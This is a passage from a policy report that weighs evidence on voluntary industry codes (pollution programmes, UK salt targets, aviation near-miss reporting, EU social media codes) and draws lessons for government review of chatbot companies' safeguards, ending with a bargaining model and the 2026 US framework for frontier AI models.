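Vidovic and Khanna took a different approach and looked only inside companies that had joined. Their sample contained 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies. Some plants had told the EPA that they were committed to the programme, and others had not. The more polluting plants were more likely to commit, but commitment made no detectable difference to their emissions between 1991 and 1995. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), however, Bi and Khanna found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. (Their Khanna is Madhu, who also worked on the 1999 study; Vidovic's co-author is Neha Khanna.)

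Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Vidovic and Khanna compared committed plants with other plants whose parent companies had also promised to cut pollution. If a company made an effort at all its plants, emissions would have fallen in both groups and the study would have shown no effect. Bi and Khanna included plants owned by companies outside the programme, so they could detect a company-wide effort, but they also had to account for every other difference between companies that join programmes and those that don't.

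Results also depend on how a study defines a participant. Gamper-Rabindran had no data on individual plants' commitments and assumed that every plant took part if its parent company did. That would hide an effect limited to the committed plants. Bi and Khanna found a weaker effect when they used company membership instead of plant membership.

The evidence is compatible with no effect or a modest one. It gives no support for crediting the programme with halving the emissions.

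Where members did improve, pressure from inspectors may have helped. Griffiths and colleagues cite research, including Innes and Sam (2008), which found that plants inspectors had visited before the programme were more likely both to join and to cut emissions. Some companies may have hoped that joining would reduce enforcement, even though the EPA had told them that members would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention".

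### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

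The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet one code's requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

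King and Lenox examined emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with and, in one statistical model, improved more slowly.

A stricter model, which compared each company with itself over time, showed no significant difference, but few companies joined or left during the study, so the model had little data with which to detect one. Neither model showed members improving faster than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully announce large cuts while improving more slowly than non-members.

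Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried harder to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining. They looked for influences on membership that should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when such pressure brings Dow in, the programme is the likely cause.

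On average, members' plants had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the gap was equal to roughly four years of reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was small and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Both versions support King and Lenox's finding that the programme did not make members cleaner.

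Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not establish why a programme meant to cut pollution might increase it. They suggested that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. A government could likewise watch chatbot companies less closely if it took their cooperation as evidence that their products were safe.

The programme did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. The estimate dropped to 0.66 when they instead matched members with similar non-members. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, but both estimates indicate fewer accidents.

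This is probably because companies have more to lose from an explosion than from ordinary pollution, which mostly harms other people. An accident can also hurt competitors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm to competitors grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the companies formed their programme. OpenAI had a similar interest in quickly fixing the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Companies have less to gain from finding out that they should have reported more users to police.

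The chemical industry responded to the criticism in 2002 by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants before and after the change and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers checked whether plants met a technical standard, and a plant could presumably meet it without polluting less.

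### Two ways to cut salt in Britain

Britain tried two successive voluntary programmes with the food industry. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 to 6 grams a day by 2010. It published targets for 85 types of food in 2006 and kept a database of the salt in products, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*. Companies could legally ignore the targets, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory.

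In 2011 the government replaced this approach with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which gave food companies more freedom to choose their own commitments. National surveys measured salt in urine that volunteers had collected over 24 hours, so the comparison does not depend on what people remembered eating or what companies reported:

| | Food Standards Agency, 2003–2010 | Responsibility Deal, from 2011 |
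|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | The agency, after consulting the industry | The companies, once the agency's 2012 targets had run out |
| How government followed progress | Independent monitoring with public results | Health department monitoring, with companies reporting on themselves |
| Threat of compulsory rules | Made repeatedly by ministers | Not part of the deal |
| Yearly fall in men's daily intake | 0.20 grams | 0.11 grams |
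| Yearly fall in women's daily intake | 0.12 grams | 0.07 grams |

Progress slowed by more than 40 percent for both men and women. Researchers later estimated that the slowdown caused about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018.

The slowdown is better established than the number of illnesses. The researchers reached 9,900 by assuming that salt intake would have kept falling at its earlier rate without the deal. Food companies may have made the easiest cuts first, so progress might have slowed anyway. When the researchers allowed for this, their estimate fell to about 6,100. They also had only two main surveys from 2011 onwards, and no similar population that had kept the old programme to compare with. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer, and suggested that progress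 had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food.

The choice of baseline can also make a salt policy look more effective. *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies* (Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues, 2017) compared English policy from 2003 to 2015 with a scenario in which salt intake stayed at its 2003 level. This baseline attributes the whole fall in intake to the policy, including any part that would have happened without it.

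The agency fell far short of its goal of cutting daily salt intake by 3.5 grams. At the measured rates, men's intake fell by about 1.4 grams over seven years and women's by about 0.8. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* cites an earlier estimate that intake fell by 1.0 gram a day between 2000 and 2018. Even a reduction of that size, if it lasts until 2050, could prevent about 83,000 cases of heart disease and 111,000 strokes across the population.

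Both salt programmes were voluntary, so comparing them is more useful for designing a chatbot review than comparing voluntary action with law. The agency set targets and measured the results itself, and ministers threatened legislation. The deal weakened all three at once, so the figures can't show which mattered most. An independent evaluation concluded that the deal had not prompted any of the recipe changes that companies pledged under it.

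### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for people to report near misses. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, funded by the FAA but run by the space agency, NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots.

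Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports, and the system has received more than two million. NASA's analysts may phone for more details before they return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They then remove other identifying information, warn the FAA about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

People report partly because they want to prevent accidents and partly because it protects them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will not normally fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns about the violation from someone else. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is not competent. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

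This offer works because the FAA has the legal power to suspend licences, so people benefit from its promise not to punish them. NASA can promise to keep a name secret, but it can't promise protection from punishment because it isn't the regulator.

The reports help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report. It is also hard to estimate how many accidents the system has prevented, because it has covered aviation across the whole country for decades and there is no obvious comparison group.

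A similar system for chatbots could collect near misses from the staff who review flagged accounts. An employee might describe a threat that a colleague dismissed and someone else caught a week later. An institute could remove the names and warn other companies whose products may have the same weakness. But chatbot reviewers don't hold a government licence. They are more likely to fear being sacked or sued for revealing confidential information, and an institute without legal powers can't protect them from either. The companies would have to agree to the protection, or a legislature would have to provide it.

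### What could carry over to chatbots?

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care, wrote that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially and have a way to change their rules. The salt and aviation programmes also have measurable targets and a regulator whose decisions matter to participants.

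**Measurable targets.** Chatbot safeguards have no agreed unit like a gram of salt or a tonne of pollution. Even with pollution, King and Lenox had to weight it by toxicity before they could compare companies. Anyone designing a single safety score for chatbots would have to decide how many missed signs of suicide risk are as bad as one set of weapons instructions, and reasonable people would disagree.

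It would be easier to set a separate target for each safeguard, as the Food Standards Agency did for each type of food. A government could ask a company to limit the share of 15-year-olds whom its age prediction treats as adults, or the time it takes for a person to read a serious threat. Some targets would need a second target to prevent cheating. For example, a target for harmful answers should come with a limit on unnecessary refusals, such as those by Meta AI's app in the McGill audit.

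These targets would measure safeguards rather than harm. The salt surveys measured how much salt people had consumed, so they did not rely on what companies said about their recipes. No comparable test can show how many people a chatbot has harmed, and voluntary codes for social media had the same problem.

Pollution researchers could also compare members of voluntary programmes with outsiders, because American law required plants above a certain size to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they had joined. Chatbot reviewers lack this advantage. Where programmes rely on voluntary figures, companies can choose what to report. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of a voluntary greenhouse gas registry in which participants' emissions rose while those of non-participants fell.

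AI companies could agree to publish figures on bans, referrals and age errors using common definitions, but those with the worst figures would have the strongest reason to stay out. A law requiring every large chatbot company to publish these figures would make it much easier to judge whether a voluntary review had worked.

Outside verification would carry over well to chatbots if the verifier checked results. Responsible Care's experience with certification suggests that checking procedures may achieve little. An auditor checking procedures at OpenAI would confirm that the company has a referral policy, a trained team and a schedule for reviewing both. Rechecking a sample of the company's past referral decisions would be more useful.

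**Sanctions for members.** American nuclear plant operators run their own safety organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to King and Lenox, it had twice given its assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

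Like the nuclear industry, AI has only a few leading companies. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI companies compete fiercely and may hesitate to report one another's failures or their own. Competition law can also restrict how members of an association punish each other. A government institute could stop working with a company that ignored its findings, but this would hurt the company only if it valued the relationship. For a serious sanction, the institute would need a regulator it could refer the case to.

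**A background threat** of legislation is the condition that carries over most easily to chatbots, because a government can make the threat without first agreeing how to measure safety. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's biggest polluters to join its Tox-Minus programme and set their own targets for cutting toxic releases. Forty-four accepted, and nine other plants joined without a formal invitation. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. Plants that refused may still have worried that the state was watching them or would impose rules later.

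Members cut emissions already subject to the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-members did. The voluntary programme seems to have worked better where a law already applied.

The threat of regulation can also make a programme's effect harder to measure. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) examined a programme for metal-finishing companies that faced a credible prospect of regulation. Griffiths and colleagues found that members did not cut emissions by more than non-members at first, but did so later. The threat helped to explain the cuts in both groups. Comparing members with non-members would miss that shared improvement, even if it was the government's main achievement.

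In economists' bargaining models, a company offers to do roughly enough to avoid the law it expects. If OpenAI behaved this way in Canada, it may have had less reason to offer more once the government put off regulating until after the review.

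## What happened when social media companies agreed to voluntary codes?

Social media companies removed much more of the hate speech reported to them after they agreed to a European Union code in 2016, but their results later got worse. Under a second EU code, on disinformation, they failed to publish much of the information they had promised. Companies dropped many of their promises on disinformation shortly before the EU brought both codes under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft took part in both codes and now run chatbots.

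### The hate speech code and its test

In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter (now X), Microsoft and YouTube agreed on a three-page code with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that proved illegal. Eight more platforms had joined by 2022.

*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission checked these promises. For about six weeks a year, civil society groups looked for illegal posts and reported them as ordinary users would. They recorded whether the company removed the post, how quickly it responded and whether it told them its decision. If a company ignored a report, some groups could report the post again as "trusted flaggers", which gave them a direct channel to the company. Twelve organisations took part in the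 first round in 2016, and 36 in the seventh in 2022.

The companies quickly began removing more of the posts reported to them. They removed 28 percent in the first round, 59 percent in May 2017 and 70 percent in the third round, according to EUbusiness. In the results published in 2020 they removed 71 percent and reviewed 90 percent of reports within 24 hours, and the Commission called the code a success (EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020)).

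Performance then declined. By 2022 the companies were removing about 64 percent of reported posts and reviewing 64 percent of reports within a day, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). This still met the code, which required them to review only a majority of reports that quickly. The companies also removed posts reported by ordinary users less often than those reported by trusted flaggers, and the gap between the two removal rates grew from 13.5 percentage points in 2021 to 25.4 in 2022.

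The groups could be wrong about what was illegal, so a removal rate of 100 percent would not have been the right goal. Facebook disagreed with them on 15.5 percent of reports in 2022. The test also did not measure how much hate speech people saw. The early rise is too large to dismiss, but the selection effect applies here too, because nobody ran the same test on similar platforms outside the code.

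### Could companies prepare for the test?

The Commission kept the exact dates of each test secret but told companies roughly when to expect it. Companies could also spot a test from the sudden burst of reports. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the test. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being tested, but doubted that this affected how they handled hate speech.

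Civil society groups investigated by running their own rounds without warning the companies. Feijoo and Berecz (2021), in *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021*, compared one such round with the official test in the same five countries. Schoorl and Feijoo (2022), in *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022*, did the same the next year with a different set of countries. Each figure below is a share of the reported posts:

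| Measure | Official round | Unannounced round |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, all platforms, 2021 | 63% | 61% |
| Received feedback, all platforms, 2021 | 64% | 46% |
| Removed by Facebook, 2022 | 61% | 61% |
| Removed by YouTube, 2022 | 92% | 37% |
| Assessed by Twitter within 24 hours, 2022 | 45% | 22% |
| Assessed by Instagram within 24 hours, 2022 | 23% | 60% |

Most removal rates did not fall much, but speed and feedback usually got worse. This may be because a company can more easily put extra staff on reports for six weeks than change its rules about what to remove. Instagram's faster responses in 2022 don't fit that explanation. The 2022 round had only 269 reports for five platforms, so its figures are uncertain. But YouTube's removal rate was also lower in the unannounced 2021 round, and in 2019 it fell 17.6 points below its last official result, according to INACH, the network of anti-hate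 groups that helped run these tests.

The timing figures are also limited because outsiders can see when a post disappears or the company replies, but not when a moderator reads the report. If YouTube reviewed a post, left it up and sent no reply, the groups recorded no assessment.

From January 2023, INACH and 21 other groups tested five platforms continuously, so the companies had no set test period to prepare for. The groups collected between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform, and Michalon found that most companies fell well short of their commitments in 2023 and 2024. The Commission held no official test in those years. It told Michalon it had cancelled the 2023 round because it was revising the code with the companies. A civil society participant said the Commission had not wanted to put "extra pressure" on the companies during the talks.

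### The disinformation code

Reviewers found that the EU's first code of practice on disinformation, from 2018, made vague promises and set goals that couldn't be measured. Nobody independent verified what companies said. ERGA, the group of European media regulators, recommended fixed reporting dates and separate data for each country in its *Report on disinformation* (2020). The revised code of 2022 was far more detailed, with 44 commitments broken down into 128 measures. Large platforms had to report every six months on a standard form that specified which explanations and figures to give.

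*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) graded the first 859 pages of reports from five companies. Each measure received 1 for a poor answer, 2 for an adequate one and 3 for a good one. The average score was 1.9, and Google had the highest at 2.1. Even excluding Twitter, the companies left out required explanations for 49 percent of the measures and required data for 58 percent. Some answers were irrelevant. For example, when asked how it helped users think critically about information, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time.

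Twitter scored 1.0, the lowest possible grade. It had left many sections empty and apparently copied other text from its website. In May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk, it withdrew from the disinformation code, as any signatory was free to do. It remained in the hate speech code.

Later reports from the other four companies were still incomplete. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) assessed Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok on eight commitments in the first half of 2024. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. The ratings depended partly on judgement, and *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) listed both of Google's high ratings as partial.

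Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts who worked on disinformation. TikTok's report received a high rating for giving researchers access to data, but the experts rated its support for research poor. Meta's report received only a partial rating, but the experts rated its support excellent. A government that relied on the companies' reports would have ranked TikTok above Meta, the opposite of the experts' ranking. Fact-checkers in the survey rarely learned whether a platform had acted on their work.

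### What changed under the Digital Services Act

The revised hate speech code became part of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) framework in January 2025, and the disinformation code followed in July. Signing is still voluntary. The change matters most for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which already have to assess and reduce serious risks under the DSA.

Independent auditors must now check every year whether these platforms keep the commitments they have signed. If the auditors find a failure, the company has a month to act on their recommendations and report back, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. A company can also cite full compliance with the codes as evidence that it is reducing risks as the law requires, while one that stays out may have to show that its own measures work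 at least as well.

If a company systematically ignores the hate speech code, regulators can encourage it to take further measures, as the Belgian regulator BIPT explains. The Commission could fine the company only if it established a breach of the DSA itself, though the company's failure to follow the code could help prove one.

Companies responded to the coming audits by promising less. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has signed the disinformation code, found that the average number of measures each platform had accepted fell from about 77 in 2022 to 53 in January 2025. Commitments to work with fact-checkers fell by 64 percent. LinkedIn dropped all of its fact-checking commitments, saying they were out of proportion to its risks, although its own assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high. TikTok kept some of its commitments on condition that similar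 platforms did the same.

Some cuts had a reasonable explanation. LinkedIn argued that terms such as "critical thinking" were too vague to audit, and companies that had banned political advertising saw no need for rules about it. But fact-checkers had complained for years that platforms were ignoring commitments they were now formally abandoning, according to EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). Until audits were due, the companies could remain signed up to those commitments without keeping them and face few consequences.

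### Results since the change

The first test under the revised hate speech code ran in November and December 2025. The five platforms that received reports had kept their promise to review most of them within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). INACH, which coordinated the test, published figures that look less reassuring for YouTube:

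| Platform | Posts removed after an ordinary user's report | Reports assessed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 77% |
| Facebook | 60% | 72% |
| X | 53% | 55% |
| Instagram | 39% | 82% |
| YouTube | 27% | 20% |

Disputed cases may explain why the two accounts differ. Every platform except X disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as errors, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel. INACH acknowledged that its members had used several channels. Excluding those cases could raise YouTube's figure, but it would need a large increase to reach half.

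INACH found considerably better results than in its own 2024 round. It is too early to credit the law, because the method had changed so much that the Commission warned against comparing the results with earlier official rounds. The platforms also removed none of the reported posts in Maltese, even when the groups supplied translations.

There is less evidence on disinformation. In 2026 the companies published their first reports covering a full six months under the DSA. Botan's study came out in July 2026 but built on the 2024 assessment, so it can't show whether the law improved compliance. The companies' latest risk assessments and audits were available by December. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found these documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI search tool to help people read them.

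### Did the codes delay the law or prepare for it?

The codes may have postponed regulation, but nobody can say whether the DSA would have come sooner without them. Compulsory audits began seven years after the first disinformation code. Germany moved faster, testing a similar voluntary agreement with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2016 and early 2017 and passing a law on removing illegal posts later in 2017. An EU law, however, needs the agreement of many governments. Michalon also points out that the Commission, like the companies, had an interest in results that made the hate speech code look effective.

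The evidence that the codes helped prepare for the law is more direct. About two-thirds of the civil society groups Michalon surveyed said the hate speech code had significantly or considerably developed their relations with platforms. After TikTok joined in 2020, it offered groups in the test trusted flagger status. A Commission official said this cooperation had inspired the DSA's provision for involving civil society in drafting codes, although the Commission then excluded the groups from its talks on the new hate speech code. The disinformation code also produced useful data. According to Democracy Reporting International, reports under the code were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for platform data under the DSA.

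The argument that voluntary codes helped the EU prepare for legislation is stronger for the hate speech code, which gave the EU a working test and dozens of groups trained to run it. The disinformation code produced a detailed reporting form, but the companies abandoned many of the promises the form was designed to track. A government could seek the same benefits without waiting indefinitely by setting a date for legislation when it agrees a voluntary code.

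### Which lessons fit chatbots?

Civil society groups could test social media companies without permission because posts are public. They could find a post, report it and check the next day whether it was still up. Only the user and OpenAI can normally see a ChatGPT conversation, so outsiders can't collect a sample of real conversations that the company's staff should have reported to police.

Outsiders can pose as users, as the McGill researchers did. But to test whether a company refers threats to the police, they would have to fake a credible threat, and if the company responded correctly, the police might send officers to investigate.

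The 24-hour target doesn't fit chatbots either. A moderator may take down a post before many people have seen it, but a chatbot user reads a harmful answer immediately. Disputes would also be harder to settle. The groups testing social media could refer to criminal law, yet companies still rejected many of their reports. There is no comparable definition of a good response to a suicidal teenager, so the reviewer and the company would need to agree on a standard before testing.

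Other lessons from the social media codes apply well to chatbots. A government should test them throughout the year, without announcing when, and in every language its citizens use. It should also test as an ordinary user, because a government institute that can contact OpenAI's engineers directly is in much the same position as a trusted flagger. A problem it reports may get a faster response than the same complaint from a parent.

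Chatbot companies may also promise less when a law approaches. Canada has OpenAI's February 2026 commitments in writing, so it can compare them with what the company offers once Parliament is ready to make such commitments binding.

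## What can a government do when a company refuses or breaks its word?

A government can rarely sue a company for refusing a voluntary review or for breaking a promise made in one. It can publicise what happened, stop working with the company, or pass the case to a regulator with statutory power. Regulators can make chatbot companies answer questions, but they are often slow. The Canadian privacy commissioners' investigation of ChatGPT took about three years, and by the time it ended OpenAI had retired the models it covered.

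### What a promise is worth in court

A memorandum of understanding normally records what two sides intend to do without letting either enforce it, but the title alone doesn't decide whether it is enforceable. In Britain and most of Canada, a court would ask whether both sides meant to be legally bound, whether each gave something in return and whether the terms were definite enough to enforce. The British government's memorandum with OpenAI fails the first test because its text rules out legal force.

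Even a binding agreement might not help much. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to cover the other side's loss, and a government that never got to test a chatbot would struggle to show how much it had lost. A government would have more leverage as a customer. A department that buys ChatGPT for its staff could make access to safeguard records a condition of the purchase, and cancel the contract if OpenAI refused.

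A public pledge is weaker still as a contract, since the company makes it to nobody in particular. But a false public statement can break consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices if it shows that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Canada's Competition Act also prohibits materially misleading claims that promote a product or a business. A private assurance to a minister would probably fall outside both countries' rules unless the company repeated it in public.

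Consumer law works better against false claims about the present than against broken promises about the future. If a company tells customers that trained staff read every serious threat within an hour, but they take a day, the claim is false. If it promises to "keep strengthening" its referral criteria but does little, a regulator would generally have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it. Most of OpenAI's commitments to Canada were promises of this kind. British Columbia's lawsuit instead challenges how OpenAI presented ChatGPT's safety.

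Regulators have occasionally punished a company over a voluntary code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's code of conduct. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it could seek a penalty in this case because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

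Google's penalty equaled about four hours of its revenue that year. Facebook paid C$9 million in 2020 to settle a Canadian case over misleading privacy claims. Canada has since raised its maximum penalty to as much as 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

### When does it pay a company to cooperate?

A simple bargaining model shows why companies agree to voluntary reviews and why they may later change their minds. Let *c* be the burden of cooperating, including staff time, the risk of leaks and the chance that reviewers find something embarrassing. Let *L* be the penalty for refusing, such as the burden of a strict new law, and *p* the chance that the government imposes it. A company that considers only these factors cooperates when *c* < *p* × *L*.

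Suppose *c* is $10 million and *L* is $100 million. Just after a disaster, the company puts the chance of a penalty at 20 percent. Refusing would cost it $20 million on average, so it cooperates. A year later, the public has lost interest and the chance has fallen to 5 percent. Refusing would now cost only $5 million on average, so the company stops cooperating, even though the review costs the same and the chatbot may be just as dangerous.

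Cooperating and refusing cost the company the same when the chance of a penalty is 10 percent. Once that chance has dropped to 5 percent, the government could win back cooperation by raising the penalty above 200 or by bringing the company's costs of cooperating below 5, perhaps by having reviewers read files on site.

Delay also helps the company. If the chance of a penalty halves every three months, it falls from 20 percent to the break-even point of 10 percent after three months and to 5 percent after six. A company that can prolong the talks over access past three months no longer has a reason to sign, so a government should settle access while ministers and the press are still paying attention. Talks between OpenAI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute were slow, though that doesn't prove OpenAI was stalling.

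A company may also offer just enough to make a penalty unlikely. In the same example, say that handing over written policies costs 3 and opening the files on individual users costs another 7. If the policies alone satisfy ministers enough to cut the chance of a penalty from 20 to 5 percent, the company pays 3 plus an expected penalty of 5, for a total of 8. Full cooperation would cost 10 even if it removed the risk completely, so the company hands over the policies and withholds the files.

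The simple formula assumes that cooperation removes the risk of a penalty. A more accurate version compares the chance of a penalty after refusing, *p*ᵣ, with the chance after cooperating, *p*ₖ. The company cooperates when *c* < (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₖ) × *L*. If *L* is 100, *c* is 10, and the risk is 20 percent after refusing and 15 percent after cooperating, then cooperating reduces the expected loss by only 5, so the company refuses. A government that intends to legislate regardless, or that punishes companies unpredictably, gives them little reason to cooperate.

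This model leaves out other reasons companies have to cooperate. A good reputation attracts customers and staff, outside testers find weaknesses for free, and clear rules make it easier to plan. If these benefits are worth *b*, the company cooperates when *c* < *p* × *L* + *b*. With *b* at 6, the company in the first example would keep cooperating even at a 5 percent chance of a penalty, because *p* × *L* + *b* would be 5 + 6 = 11, which is more than its *c* of 10.

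There is evidence for these motives. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argued against coercion by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had let the government test models before release since 2024. Just Security, a law and policy site, observed that industries often accept voluntary rules for self-interested reasons. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June 2026 some people in the technology industry wanted a return to Biden-era regulation because the Trump administration's policy had become hard to predict.

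But these benefits shrink when reviewers ask for the file on a user who killed people.

The model is also better at explaining past behaviour than at predicting future behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely a Canadian law seemed to the company in February 2026, and its executives may never have estimated this. Almost any decision fits some choice of *p*, *L* and *b*. The model is mainly useful for showing a government which of these variables it can change.

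### The American framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide when a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government would have access for up to 30 days before the company released the model to "trusted partners", whom the government would help to select.

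A legal analysis published by Mondaq noted that the administration had earlier considered 90 days. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", so on paper a developer could decline.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government also used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw the newly released Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

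Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. It said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the intelligence company Stratfor. The Commerce Department cleared a limited release of Mythos 5 on the same day.

### Is it licensing?

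Critics with differing politics have called the result licensing. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) wrote that the restriction on GPT-5.6 showed the government was not singling out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a programme presented as voluntary testing was in practice compulsory approval before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

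The argument depends on what happened to the models. OpenAI had a product ready and no law required it to get permission, but it still waited, having just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market. In the bargaining model, one visible use of export controls raised *p* for every developer.

The first argument against the word "licensing" is the text of the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the disclaimer ruled out an approval agency for AI like the one for medicines. It also pointed out that the order creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. Export controls are a separate power that long predates the order. A developer that ignored the framework would not break the order, and the government would need some other legal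 basis to stop it.

A normal licensing system also gives companies criteria they can read, a date by which to expect a decision and a way to appeal, none of which they had in June 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing and suggested that the government's long-running feud with Anthropic may have contributed to the ban. It noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

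"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, though not the law, because both companies needed the government's agreement to release their models when and to whom they wanted. The label matters less than how the threat worked. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for almost two years and still lost access to its own customers for nearly three weeks. If cooperation doesn't protect a company, the threat of punishment is a weaker reason to cooperate, however large the punishment. The framework could have fixed this by setting out what a company must do to avoid punishment, but the administration had not published it by mid-October.

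The episode is also of limited use for reviews of consumer safeguards. The order concerns cyber capabilities. Export controls can stop a release, but they are badly suited to finding out how a company handles a suicidal teenager. Canada also couldn't use export controls on OpenAI's models, because they are exported from the United States.

### What the Canadian privacy commissioners obtained

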